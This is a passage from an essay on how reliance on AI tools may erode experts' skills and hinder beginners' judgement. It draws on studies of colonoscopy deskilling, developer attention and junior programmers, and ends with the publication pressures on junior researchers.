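Narayanan's advice implies that people who master a task before using AI for it are protected from the spiral. A 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, gives a reason to doubt this. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. All 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

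The study compared procedures that these doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The cause is less certain because this was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients could also have differed in ways the researchers didn't account for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which might be easier to reverse than a real loss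 of skill.

Either explanation suggests that past mastery may not be enough. Pilots who use an autopilot still have to practise flying by hand, and an expert who uses AI every day may also need to do some of their work without it. Narayanan's ten hours a week would help only partly, because learning new skills doesn't maintain the old ones.

His habit of checking whether he feels exhausted may not reveal the problem either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 software developers tried to understand code with and without AI while responding to small physical signals from a device. A slower response suggests that the main task leaves less attention to spare. The developers responded 11.2% more slowly when they used AI, and stayed slower during a later test without it. Yet they rated the work about equally difficult either way. Most did too well on the test for the researchers to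 tell whether AI had affected their accuracy.

This experiment was small and didn't measure exhaustion after a whole day, but it suggests that people are poor judges of how hard they are working with AI. Effort also isn't a reliable sign of learning, since someone who spends the day correcting five agents' mistakes may go home exhausted without having learned anything. A better check would be to do a familiar task without AI every month or so and compare speed and number of mistakes with earlier attempts.

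### How to acquire judgement

Narayanan told his audience to build taste and judgement but didn't explain how. His own judgement comes from decades of research, much of it done before language models could help.

Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University who has programmed for 40 years, is enthusiastic about coding agents but thinks they work best for people who already know a great deal. *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (Krishnamurthi, 2026) advises students to leave university "as close to middle-aged as possible" in their thinking, through long practice by hand. This practice teaches them to notice weak arguments and missing evidence. Without that ability, they may not realise that AI has led them to fail.

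This is a plausible account of how today's experts learned, but it doesn't show that everyone must learn the same way. Some of the manual work was probably a waste of time. A teacher could instead give students many more examples of good and bad work than they would meet by chance. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students had to find and fix deliberate errors in AI-written code. They reported practising reading and tracing code, though the study relied on their own accounts of what they learned. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI's code, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

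Research students could do something similar with experiments. A supervisor might give them ten AI-written analyses, three with serious flaws, ask them which results they trust, and then show them the answers. They would get quick feedback on their judgement, whereas someone who chooses a bad research question may not find out for a year.

At work, beginners also learn from more experienced colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. Some protected themselves with strict rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand. In 12 of 13 interviews, the developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about things like syntax, but they still asked about business rules and overall software design. Spending these conversations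 on harder matters could help them develop judgement, but a senior colleague who never hears the simple questions may miss a basic misunderstanding.

Avoiding AI isn't a good solution either, because a student who never uses an agent won't learn where agents tend to go wrong. *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* (2026) urged Harvard's class of 2026 to use AI as much as they could. Its author had talked to Harvard students and realised that many weren't using coding agents. One reader called this advice very sad and thought universities should encourage students to learn, create and explore. Students can do both if they do some work with agents and some without.

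### Who can afford the time

Narayanan's approach also takes time that junior researchers may not have. Suppose two of them work 50 hours a week, and AI lets them do the same work in 40. If one spends the ten saved hours on learning and the other spends them on more papers, the second will produce 25% more than the first.

If learning makes the first researcher 0.5% more productive each week and the second doesn't improve at all, the first will match the second's weekly output after about 45 weeks and the second's total output after about 88. A new doctoral student can perhaps wait that long, but someone who needs another job within a year can't. The wait would be longer if the second researcher also learned something from writing the extra papers.

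Junior researchers face this choice differently from a tenured professor because they compete for jobs partly on how much they publish. In fields where companies are already hiring fewer beginners, applicants may feel they have to use every hour AI saves them to look productive. A university could give junior researchers time to learn and could assess some of their work without AI. It would then have to accept that they publish fewer papers in the short term, and a funder that counts papers might penalise it.
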